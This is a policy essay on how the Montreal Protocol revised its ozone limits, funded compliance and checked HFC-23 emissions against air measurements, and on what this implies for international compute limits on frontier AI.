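The original 1987 voting rule required a two-thirds majority from Parties that together accounted for at least half of the Parties' consumption. The United States and the European Community together used well over half of the CFCs, so they could jointly block any proposal. The original text, preserved in one edition of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, made the second CFC cut, to 50 per cent, automatic unless two-thirds of the Parties voting, with two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A few large consumers could therefore keep the cut in place even if every other country wanted to drop it.

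In London the Parties replaced the consumption test with the present double majority (Ozone Secretariat, *The London Amendment (1990)*). Developing countries used few CFCs, so they had almost no weight under the old rule, but under the new one a majority of them can block a proposal. By the late 1990s most of the remaining consumption was in developing countries, so the old rule would have given the countries phasing out last a veto over faster cuts.

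The Parties are not known to have ever voted on an adjustment. They avoid voting even on appointments. In 2023 they elected members of the governing bodies by acclamation, "avoiding a vote", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023). The voting rule may still have some influence, because a lone objector knows that the others could outvote it. It's hard to tell how much, since a government that gives way to avoid being outvoted has no reason to say so.

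Adding a new chemical requires an amendment. The Parties can adopt one by a two-thirds majority, but it binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification takes years. DeSombre reports that by September 1999, 136 of the Protocol's 170 Parties had ratified the London Amendment and 99 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. The latest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, had 176 of a possible 198 ratifications in November 2026, according to Ozone Secretariat figures in allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Iran, Iraq, Algeria and Ukraine were among the 22 that had not ratified it.

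### The record from London to Kigali

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Those of 1990 and 1992 changed the limits on CFCs most. For industrialised countries, the maximum consumption as a share of the 1986 level became:

| Decision | Limits on the five original CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
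| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

**London, 1990.** In their first assessment, in 1989, the scientists warned that atmospheric chlorine would at least double over the next century even if every country kept to the 1987 limits. To restore ozone over Antarctica, the world would have to eliminate CFCs, halons and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The technology panel thought industry could cut CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000.

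Governments went slightly further than the engineers on CFCs and chose a complete phase-out. They agreed to end most uses of halons by the same date, and they amended the treaty to cover the two solvents and the remaining fully halogenated CFCs, which closed the gap that the scientific working group had pointed out in 1987. The technology panel considered a cut of about 90 per cent in methyl chloroform feasible by 2000, but the amendment required only 70 per cent by then, with zero in 2005. Governments set no limit on HCFCs, the main replacements for CFCs, and only required countries to report how much they made and traded.

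In May 1989, months before the panels finished their reports, about 80 governments declared in Helsinki that they wanted to end CFCs by 2000 at the latest. The panels then showed that this deadline was feasible and that other chemicals also had to be phased out.

**Copenhagen, 1992.** The next scientific assessment, in 1991, found that ozone over the middle latitudes was falling in spring and summer as well as in winter. People are outdoors more in those seasons and the sun is stronger, so the loss posed a greater health risk. The technology panel now judged that industrialised countries could eliminate nearly all the controlled chemicals between 1995 and 1997. Two years earlier, it had expected this to take until about 2000. The London deadline had pushed companies to find substitutes, which made an earlier deadline feasible.

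The Parties brought the phase-out of CFCs forward to 1996 and of halons to 1994, with exemptions for essential uses. Politicians had again moved first. In February, President George H. W. Bush had announced that the United States would stop making CFCs by the end of 1995. The Parties also began to control HCFCs and methyl bromide, but much less strictly. They allowed industrialised countries to use HCFCs until 2030 and agreed only to a freeze on methyl bromide.

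The Parties turned that freeze into a phase-out in two further steps. In 1994 the scientists compared the remaining options and found that ending emissions of methyl bromide from farming and industry in 2001 would reduce the excess of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the next 50 years by 13 per cent, while ending HCFC emissions by 2004 would reduce it by 5 per cent. The Parties' decisions roughly followed this ranking. In 1995 they set 2010 as the end date for methyl bromide in industrialised countries, and in 1997 they brought it forward to 2005. They changed the HCFC cap only slightly, lowering one part of it from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent of 1989 CFC consumption.

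**Montreal, 2007.** By the mid-2000s developing countries were producing HCFCs rapidly, and the treaty encouraged this. It would freeze their consumption in 2016 at its 2015 level, so every extra tonne consumed in 2015 would have raised their allowance for the next 24 years. In 2006 scientists estimated that ozone over the middle latitudes would recover by about 2049, five years later than they had estimated in 2002. They attributed the delay to higher expected emissions of HCFC-22 and of CFCs from old refrigerators and foams.

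In September 2007 the Parties changed the baseline to the average of 2009 and 2010 and brought the freeze forward to 2013. Developing countries must now cut HCFCs by 97.5 per cent by 2030, ten years before the old end date, and may use the remainder mainly for repairing existing equipment. Governments did much less about the other cause of the delay. The Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals, so a country can comply while CFCs leak from its scrapped refrigerators.

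Adjustments can also relax a limit. In 2018 the Parties let countries use the last few per cent of HCFCs for servicing fire-fighting equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns, in addition to repairing refrigeration equipment.

**Kigali, 2016.** HFCs don't harm ozone, so the original case for controls did not apply to them. Their use was growing because the Protocol had phased out the chemicals they replaced. Du Toit (2024), in *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*, reports that HFC consumption rose from almost nothing in 1990 to the equivalent of more than 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2010. According to the 2014 scientific assessment, yearly emissions could reach the equivalent of 8.8 billion tonnes by 2050, close to the peak for CFCs. A later estimate that du Toit cites is about half as high.

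Micronesia and Mauritius had proposed controls in 2009. China, India and others objected that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties and that HCFCs should be dealt with first. Better measurements could not settle this dispute, because both sides accepted that HFCs warm the climate. Agreement took seven years, and du Toit does not attribute it to any single cause. She mentions the Secretariat's quiet diplomacy, appeals to the treaty's past success, and a joint statement by India and the United States in June 2016 that linked an amendment to more money for developing countries.

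The Kigali Amendment uses the same kind of basket, with different weights. Officials multiply the quantity of each HFC by its global warming potential, which measures its effect on the climate relative to the same mass of carbon dioxide and ranges from 53 to 14,800. Industrialised countries must cut their totals by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024 and must cut them by 10 per cent by 2029 and 30 per cent by 2035. India, Pakistan, Iran and seven Gulf and Middle Eastern states have until 2028 to begin their freeze. No country has to reach zero. The technology panel had reported that air conditioners in very hot countries were harder to convert, and the Parties created an exemption for this equipment.

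### Why governments accepted tighter limits

Substitutes made agreement much easier. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards without CFC-113, or to solder them so they needed no cleaning, and the technology panel's committees shared what worked. DeSombre emphasises commercial interests more. Several large CFC producers also developed the replacements, so a ban created a market for their new products. American companies expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. DeSombre also warns against generalising from this case, because the chemicals were specific and man-made and had a fairly limited range of uses.

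Each substitute made one agreement possible and later became the subject of another, because it also caused environmental harm. HCFC-22 still destroys some ozone. HFC-134a destroys none, but a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 1,360 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

#### Time and trade

During their ten extra years, developing countries could increase their use of the original CFCs and halons to 0.3 kilograms per person a year. About four billion people lived in developing countries in 1990, so this limit allowed them roughly 1.2 million tonnes a year in total, about as much as the whole world produced in 1985. The delay made it easier for these countries to join, but by itself it could have undone the cuts elsewhere.

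Article 4 of the treaty made it costly to stay out. Parties had to stop importing the original CFCs and halons from non-Parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Later, they also had to stop importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Negotiators had also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but left the Parties to determine whether this was feasible. In 1993 the Parties decided it was not, because a cleaned board carries hardly any trace of the solvent.

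The London Amendment extended these rules to Parties that refuse an amendment. A country that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-Party for trade in that chemical. Amendments are still voluntary, but a country that rejects one may lose access to the chemicals it covers.

Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that trade limits were essential to the Montreal Protocol's success. Once enough countries had joined, each remaining country was better off joining, and companies could no longer escape the rules by moving abroad. This argument is convincing for a small country that imported all its CFCs, but it explains less about China and India, which could make their own for a large home market. The trade rules were already in the 1987 text, but both countries stayed out until other countries offered money.

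#### The Multilateral Fund

The Parties created the Multilateral Fund in London. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expenses that result from complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. The first budget, for 1991–1993, was $160 million, plus up to $80 million if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

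The Fund's Executive Committee, made up of seven developing and seven industrialised countries, has been willing to withhold funding. DeSombre reports that at its third meeting it rejected every work programme from the UN agencies and the World Bank because the plans were confusing and overlapped. When China asked for help to convert one halon plant while building others, the committee restricted payments for closing factories in countries that were still adding capacity. By the end of 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries.

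The London Amendment also states that developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" finance and access to technology. Without this provision, the later adjustments would probably have been much harder to agree on, because a majority of developing countries could have blocked them.

### The estimate and the money in 2026

The technology panel estimates the Fund's needs every three years, and governments decide how much to pay. In the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), the May estimate for 2027–2029 breaks down as follows, in millions of dollars:

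| Purpose | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Phasing out HCFCs | 451 | 573 |
| Reducing HFCs | 702–781 | 970–1,053 |
| National ozone offices and running costs | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 1,282–1,361 | 1,672–1,755 |

Much of the difference between the two ends comes from timing. The panel calculated what developing countries would need for HFCs over nine years and offered two ways of spreading the payments. The slower schedule moves about $270 million from 2027–2029 to later periods. Governments have to choose how early to pay, because engineers' estimates of what it costs to convert a factory don't settle that question.

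In July governments asked the panel to rerun its figures with other cost assumptions, including ones based on past projects. The new range, which allAfrica reported from the Kigali talks in November, was $1.230–1.692 billion, only about 4 per cent lower than before. The Parties then agreed on $695 million, which is 57 per cent of the new low end. Of that, $360 million is new money, the smallest amount in any of the Fund's twelve replenishments. The previous low was $400 million, not adjusted for inflation.

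If the Fund covers the panel's low estimates for HCFCs and running costs in full, about $115 million will remain for HFCs, a sixth of the panel's low estimate for them. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package "adequate", and the HFC money may still be enough to meet the limits that apply before 2030. China and India, the two developing countries that the panel considered for HFC production funding, already make much less of these chemicals than their coming limits allow. The 30 per cent cut in 2035 is at greater risk, because countries need to start converting factories years ahead.

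A developing country can notify the Secretariat that it has taken all practicable steps but cannot meet its limits for lack of finance or technology. The other Parties must then consider the matter at their next meeting, and may not start non-compliance proceedings against the country before then.

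## Limits on AI that could be revised as knowledge grows

The ozone treaties came in three steps: a framework for cooperation in 1985, limits in 1987 and a series of revisions from 1990. Some proposals for AI copy this sequence. In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing for a Canadian think tank, suggested a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, in which governments would first agree on aims and then add protocols on particular problems. Other authors keep the three elements but change their order, because they fear that AI will advance too far while governments are still studying it.

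### Restrictions first

Most people who want to limit AI want the limits to last only until further development is safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks who would decide when it is safe, and how. Finke looked at eight cases, including the NPT and the ozone treaties, and found no treaty that specifies when its purpose has been achieved. Instead, the treaties mainly set rules for a state that wants to leave.

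Finke imagines China and the NATO countries limiting the compute a developer may use to train any one model, and later raising the limit in steps. Each increase is allowed by an event called a "relaxation condition". Finke grades possible conditions on four criteria: accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real danger, even if companies try to meet it only on paper), verifiability (whether members can tell that a developer or government has met it), sovereignty (how free governments remain to act on their own judgement) and precedent in earlier treaties.

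| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
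| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Left to a later specification | n/a | n/a | High | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Only "preparedness", which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, gets a high grade for accuracy. However, nobody knows how to turn it into a precise condition. Members could ask a council of experts whether AI is safe enough, but a government that worries more about unemployment than about rogue AI might reject the answer.

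A specific test is easier to check, but a system can pass it without being safe. Finke describes a safeguard against misuse that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten harmful requests. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people found such a method within five days.

Some of the grades look too high. The absence of AI incidents scores high for verifiability, but Finke notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused an incident. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose.

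Finke recommends applying the limits from the start, for five years, and settling the conditions during that time. A new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the members would have to agree to them. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is shorter than in most treaties. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, which took about four months, so a member that saw an outsider start building one could leave before it was finished.

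This reverses the order of the Vienna Convention, under which governments did research first and left the limits for later. Finke's main reason is that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI capabilities grow exponentially. A period under the limits would also show how they affect safety research, which could help the new organisation write better conditions.

Irreversibility is another reason to start with restrictions. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips but running it takes only a few, and that a government could probably never prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could start with a weak limit and tighten it three years later, because the extra chlorine would eventually leave the stratosphere.

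Under Finke's plan, the agreement ends after five years unless members act, so a government that wants the limits gone can let them lapse by rejecting every proposed condition. Under the original Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the cut to 50 per cent would happen unless a large majority voted against it. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members, rather than all members, could approve the conditions. That would make blocking harder, but countries outside the group might be less willing to join.

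### A draft treaty with numbers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have written out a full treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, as Barnett does, and they believe that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement. It measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs, and sets these limits:

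- above 10²⁴ operations, a ban;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, training only with the approval of American and Chinese inspectors, using methods from an approved list;
- below 10²², no approval or monitoring;
- for further training of models that already exist, a ban above 10²³.

The ban would affect more than frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models. Scher and colleagues admit that their limits are guesses, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and say they set them low for that reason.

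A new Coalition Technical Body would test models trained under supervision to check whether the limits were still appropriate. Its Director-General could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either country could veto a change. The council would also appoint the Director-General and could dismiss them. Other Parties could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

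An ozone adjustment takes at least a year to go from proposal to binding limit, and a majority of developing countries can block it. Under this draft, by contrast, two governments would set limits for everyone else. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that fewer governments can act faster. The technical advice would also be less independent than in the ozone regime, because the council could dismiss the head of the body that gives it.

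The paper argues that the two vetoes would protect the limits from pressure to relax them. However, either government could also refuse to lower a limit that had become too weak. This is a bigger problem for AI than for chemicals, because a given amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, while a tonne of CFC-11 does about as much damage one year as the next.

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch a route closer to the Vienna Convention. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, then exchange information about data centres and give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Scher and colleagues present this path as hypothetical and accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the full treaty. Governments may therefore leave limits until later, as the Vienna Convention did, even if Finke is right that this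 is too slow.

### Compute and ozone-depleting potential

Regulators can count compute, and ozone-depleting potential was useful partly because they could count it too. Developers can also estimate compute before training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that.

Compute corresponds to the tonnes in the ozone formula, but AI has no agreed equivalent of the weights that convert tonnes into harm. The danger from a model trained with 10²⁴ operations depends on the training data, the methods and the model's purpose. It also depends on how people run the model, because many current models perform better with more computation per answer.

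Compute also doesn't add up across models the way chlorine adds up in the atmosphere. Chlorine from two factories accumulates in the same stratosphere, so the Protocol can limit a country's total and let the country choose where to cut. Two models each trained with half as much compute are not equivalent to one larger model, so a compute limit has to apply to each training run, and a government cannot offset a run that exceeds it by cutting back elsewhere.

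Researchers' concept of "effective compute" could supply a weight. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. A treaty could limit effective compute and have a panel publish the multiplier every year, but experts would have to roughly agree on its size.

Estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient are so far too uncertain to set a single multiplier for adjusting compute limits. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. By comparison, the two Würzburg estimates of halon-1301's ozone-depleting potential differed by a factor of only 1.4. Using one multiplier for all developers would also be unfair to some of them, because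 their methods and data differ in quality.

### How fast a fixed limit weakens

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a limit *L* has to fall to *L*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years to keep the same capability out of reach. For a limit that starts at 10²⁴ operations:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Equivalent limit after one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² |
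| 3-fold | 3 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²² |
| 10-fold | 1 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored data centres. They calculate that 16 chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold a year, the training limit would have to drop to that level in just over four years to remain equivalent. At Ho's tenfold rate, it would have to do so in two. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. The Montreal Protocol has no restriction as intrusive as this, and its Parties wanted chemists to keep inventing.

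Most estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress are uncertain. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds rates from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives one of the highest figures. MIRI favours a halt, and a high figure strengthens the case for acting soon, though Scher and colleagues themselves use a rate of threefold a year.

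Epoch AI also publishes a similar-looking figure, but for the cost of running a finished model. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of getting a given level of performance from AI has fallen by 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a science test for about 30 cents a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for a few hundredths of a cent.

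Running costs can fall because chips get cheaper or companies compete harder, neither of which changes the number of operations needed to train a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025), as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tries to remove both effects and attributes a roughly threefold yearly improvement to algorithms. The price and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model uses can also fall at different rates. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that scoring about 27 per cent on the mathematics test FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, but the cost fell only about threefold.

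A panel revising a training limit would need figures for training compute. The price of running a model instead helps estimate how many people could afford to run a dangerous one once someone had trained it.

A limit on training compute might slow the algorithmic progress that would make it less effective. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured progress to a few innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger. Ho reports that in the paper's experiments the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers who couldn't use larger runs would miss some of these gains. But the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of the proposed limit, so applying their results to runs near the limit is a long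 extrapolation. Ho also thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data, which developers could keep improving under a limit.

### Thresholds for capabilities

In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. They said, for example, that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or autonomously carry out a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses. Scientists can test whether a model is able to attack a computer network unaided, but governments would have to decide what counts as a serious loss.

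Finke thinks that limits of this kind might not need relaxation conditions, because they would target the danger directly. But it is hard to define a capability so precisely that a developer cannot get round the definition, and to agree on which capabilities are too valuable to ban. A regulator also cannot test a model until someone has trained at least part of it, and by then it may be too late if Barnett is right about copies.

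*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a legal limit on compute that the regulator would update using a broad set of capability tests. The limit would remain on compute because tests for dangerous capabilities miss dangers that nobody has thought of. If a new model needed only 2 × 10²³ operations to reach an overall score that used to take 10²⁴, the regulator would cut the limit to a fifth of its previous level.

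This neatly turns a measurement into a limit, but it would give developers a reason to hide their best methods, since revealing an efficient model would lower the limit for everyone. Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests without making them generally more capable, which would lower the limit unnecessarily. Al Ramiah and colleagues say the tests are still imprecise and would need a substantial safety margin.

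### The speed of revision

The ozone panels report every four years. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the "time horizon" of AI systems was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If this rate continued, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over *m* months:

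| Interval | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days: an emergency change under the draft AI treaty | 0.3 | 1.2-fold |
| 8 months: an early ozone adjustment, from adoption to taking effect | 2.2 | 5-fold |
| 1 year: the ozone Parties' meetings | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 3 years: the draft AI treaty's review conferences | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| 4 years: the ozone assessments | 13.3 | 10,000-fold |

The bottom row is not a forecast. METR found that public models could already handle tasks of up to 27 hours. Ten thousand times that is more than a century of full-time work, and the measure means little at that scale. Task length also does not measure danger. But the objection holds even if progress slows a lot. If the doubling time were three times as long, the horizon would still grow about twentyfold between two ozone-style assessments.

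One reply is that a permanent technical body could work continuously, as TEAP does between the four-yearly assessments, and update its advice every month if necessary. This would speed up the assessment but not the decision, which would still have to wait for governments.

Governments could also delegate some decisions. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to update compute thresholds without a full vote of the European Parliament. The Director-General's 30-day power in the draft by Scher and colleagues goes further, because it covers bans. The EU can delegate partly because its parliament and courts can overrule the Commission. A worldwide body would have weaker checks, and a mistaken change could stop very expensive projects.

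An automatic rule would not require a meeting or an official's judgement. It could follow test results, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, or lower the limit by a fixed factor every year unless governments decided otherwise. The original CFC schedule worked much like this, so companies could plan years ahead. The right factor for AI is very uncertain, but even a modest one would correct for some of the erosion, and governments could adjust it later.

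These methods would probably be fast enough to keep a limit roughly current, but they would do much less to shorten the time governments need to agree on the first one. At METR's rate, a gap as long as the one between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol would span about eight doublings.

### Rewards for joining

The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and several AI proposals would do the same. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to non-members. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but they would need the agreement of both the United States and China to sell manufacturing equipment, in case a country joined, built up a chip industry and then left.

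Banning exports of AI chips to non-members could be effective because so few companies make advanced chips or the machines needed to produce them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Most countries could not make their own AI chips, just as small importers could not make their own CFCs. China already produces some notable chips of its own, so the threat of losing imports would influence it less, as it did with CFCs. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries over the internet unless members banned that too.

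A member that wanted to leave would also have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. By Finke's standard, this takes away a lot of sovereignty, and it might discourage governments from joining. No state has left either of the ozone treaties, although both allow members to withdraw on a year's notice without giving up any equipment.

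Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), propose using trade to support certification. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies or models, after checking that they enforce agreed standards on their own developers. Day-to-day regulation would stay with national authorities, which know their own companies and laws. Members would stop importing goods made with the help of AI in uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them.

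The import ban has the same weakness as the ban on circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, an idea that the parties to the Montreal Protocol abandoned. Customs officers cannot tell from a car part whether AI helped to design it, so they would have to trust the exporter's declaration or stop a much wider range of goods from the country. Export controls on chips are easier to apply because the chips themselves are the controlled item.

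Proposals to share benefits are less detailed. Scher and colleagues would offer members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and suggest pooling resources so that countries could benefit from AI without running their own programmes. The Multilateral Fund could calculate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but most countries have no frontier AI developer to convert. They would give up the future use of better models, which is much harder to price. Guaranteed access to existing models and computing power might suit them better than cash.

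### Products without a substitute

Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and didn't care which gas was in the pipes, so chemical companies could replace CFCs with something safer and sell it to the same customers. Frontier AI developers have no replacement product that a ban would help them sell. Their customers pay for capability itself, and the skill that lets a model repair software also helps it find weaknesses to attack.

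This is a serious difference, but it matters less for some uses than for others. Many customers don't need the newest model. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows people to keep running existing models, and lets the technical body exempt activities such as training AI for medicine or self-driving cars. Falling prices would also help, since abilities that were expensive a year or two ago are now cheap. Unfortunately, some of the efficiency gains that lower prices for users also weaken the limit on training.

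Companies may also accept a limit if it binds their competitors. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. An AI company gives up nothing by saying it would like everyone to slow down. American CFC makers also wanted limits to bind their competitors, but several of them had replacements to sell as well.

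Conditions for relaxing a limit might create some of the missing commercial interest. If governments promised to raise the limit for developers with a proven way to train powerful models safely, the first company to find one would gain an advantage, much as a chemical company did with a new refrigerant. The promise would also attract companies that only wanted to pass the test, so it would need an accurate condition, which Finke could not yet specify. Chemical companies had a clearer target because a chemist can show that a refrigerant contains no chlorine or bromine, while no test of an AI model is yet as conclusive.

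## Checking reported emissions against the atmosphere

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors. Parties report their own production and trade figures every year, and the Ozone Secretariat compares them with each Party's limits. A government could report a false figure or unknowingly pass one on from a company. But most of the chemicals the treaty controls eventually reach the air, where independent scientists can measure them. AI developers leave no comparable trace when they train a model.

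Most of the measurements come from two networks, one run by NOAA and the other, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), run by an international group of research institutes. Both sample the air at remote coasts, islands and mountains, where no nearby factory distorts the readings.

### From a concentration to a tonnage

Winds spread a long-lived gas around the world within a year or two, so a few remote stations can show how much of it the atmosphere holds. Emissions add to that amount, while sunlight and chemical reactions slowly remove some of it. Scientists can therefore calculate emissions from two quantities:

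emissions = yearly growth of the gas in the atmosphere + amount destroyed that year

The amount destroyed is roughly the total in the atmosphere divided by the gas's average lifetime.

One example is HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making HCFC-22. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) gives its average concentration in 2023 as 36.8 parts per trillion (molecules per trillion molecules of air), up 0.97 parts per trillion from 2022.

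To convert this to tonnes, one needs the size of the atmosphere, which is about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air (a mole is a fixed number of molecules, about 6 × 10²³). A trillionth of that is 1.77 × 10⁸ moles. A mole of HFC-23 weighs 70 grams, so one part per trillion is about 12.4 thousand tonnes. The gas has a lifetime of 228 years, according to a scientific assessment that du Toit cites. For 2023:

- growth: 0.97 × 12.4 = 12.0 thousand tonnes
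- destruction: 36.8 × 12.4 ÷ 228 = 2.0 thousand tonnes
- emissions: 12.0 + 2.0 = 14.0 thousand tonnes

Montzka and colleagues used a model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes and estimated HFC-23 emissions at 14.2 ± 0.7 thousand tonnes. HFC-23 breaks down so slowly that a 10 per cent error in its assumed lifetime would change the estimate by only about 200 tonnes.

Other measurements support the result. Between 2012 and 2024, HFC-23 increased by 1.03 parts per trillion a year at an altitude of roughly 10 to 15 kilometres, according to satellite data, and by 1.07 at ground stations. The gas is also more concentrated in the northern hemisphere, where most of the factories are, and the difference between the hemispheres shrank after 2019 as the calculated emissions fell.

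### The missing HFC-23

The Parties' own reports add up to far less, as figures from Montzka and colleagues and from TEAP show:

| HFC-23 | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Formed in HCFC and HFC factories, before any destruction (reported, 2023) | 24,376 |
| Escaped from those factories (reported, 2023) | 959 |
| Escaped from all known sources, including those factories (TEAP estimate) | 1,500–3,500 |
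| Escaped from all sources (calculated from air samples, 2023) | 14,200 ± 700 |

According to the reports, factories destroyed or captured about 96 per cent of the HFC-23 they generated. But if they were the main source of the gas in the air, they must have released about half of what they generated.

TEAP looked for other sources of HFC-23 and estimated leaks from the manufacture of fluorine-based plastics and computer chips, from fire-fighting systems and very cold freezers, and from hydrochloric acid that leaves HCFC-22 factories with HFC-23 dissolved in it. Some of these estimates are very rough, such as the range of 10 to 1,000 tonnes for acid and other waste and product streams. Even so, about 10,000 tonnes a year remain unexplained. HFC-23 has a global warming potential of 14,800, so this is equivalent to roughly 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

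Between 1995 and 2014 the two methods agreed closely, differing by an average of 700 ± 1,000 tonnes. For part of that time, factories in developing countries, mostly in China, destroyed HFC-23 under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, which paid them in carbon credits and had the destruction verified. The gap began to widen in 2015 and reached about 15,000 tonnes within four or five years, while a few developing countries reported destroying much more HFC-23 than before.

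Montzka and colleagues don't say whether factories destroyed less than they reported or emissions from another source increased. The timing favours the first explanation, and TEAP found no significant new source or change in production methods since 2015. But the factories must have destroyed some of the gas, since the gap was smaller than the amount they reported destroying.

#### Where it comes from

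Remote stations cannot show which country a gas came from. To identify the country, scientists need a station close to the source that samples the air many times a day. When the wind blows from an industrial region, the concentration of the gas rises above the background level. Scientists use weather models to trace the air back to where it came from, then calculate which pattern of emissions best explains all the peaks.

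Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, is well placed to do this for eastern China. Its measurements give HFC-23 emissions of 5,600 ± 700 tonnes from that region in 2023, while China reported about 900 tonnes for the whole country. The difference accounts for 40 ± 10 per cent of the global gap. Emissions from eastern China peaked at about 8,000 tonnes in 2019, and their decline since then accounts for around four-fifths of the global decline. Chinese scientists measuring from Guangzhou got a figure of 6,700 ± 3,100 tonnes for 2021–2022, which is compatible but less precise.

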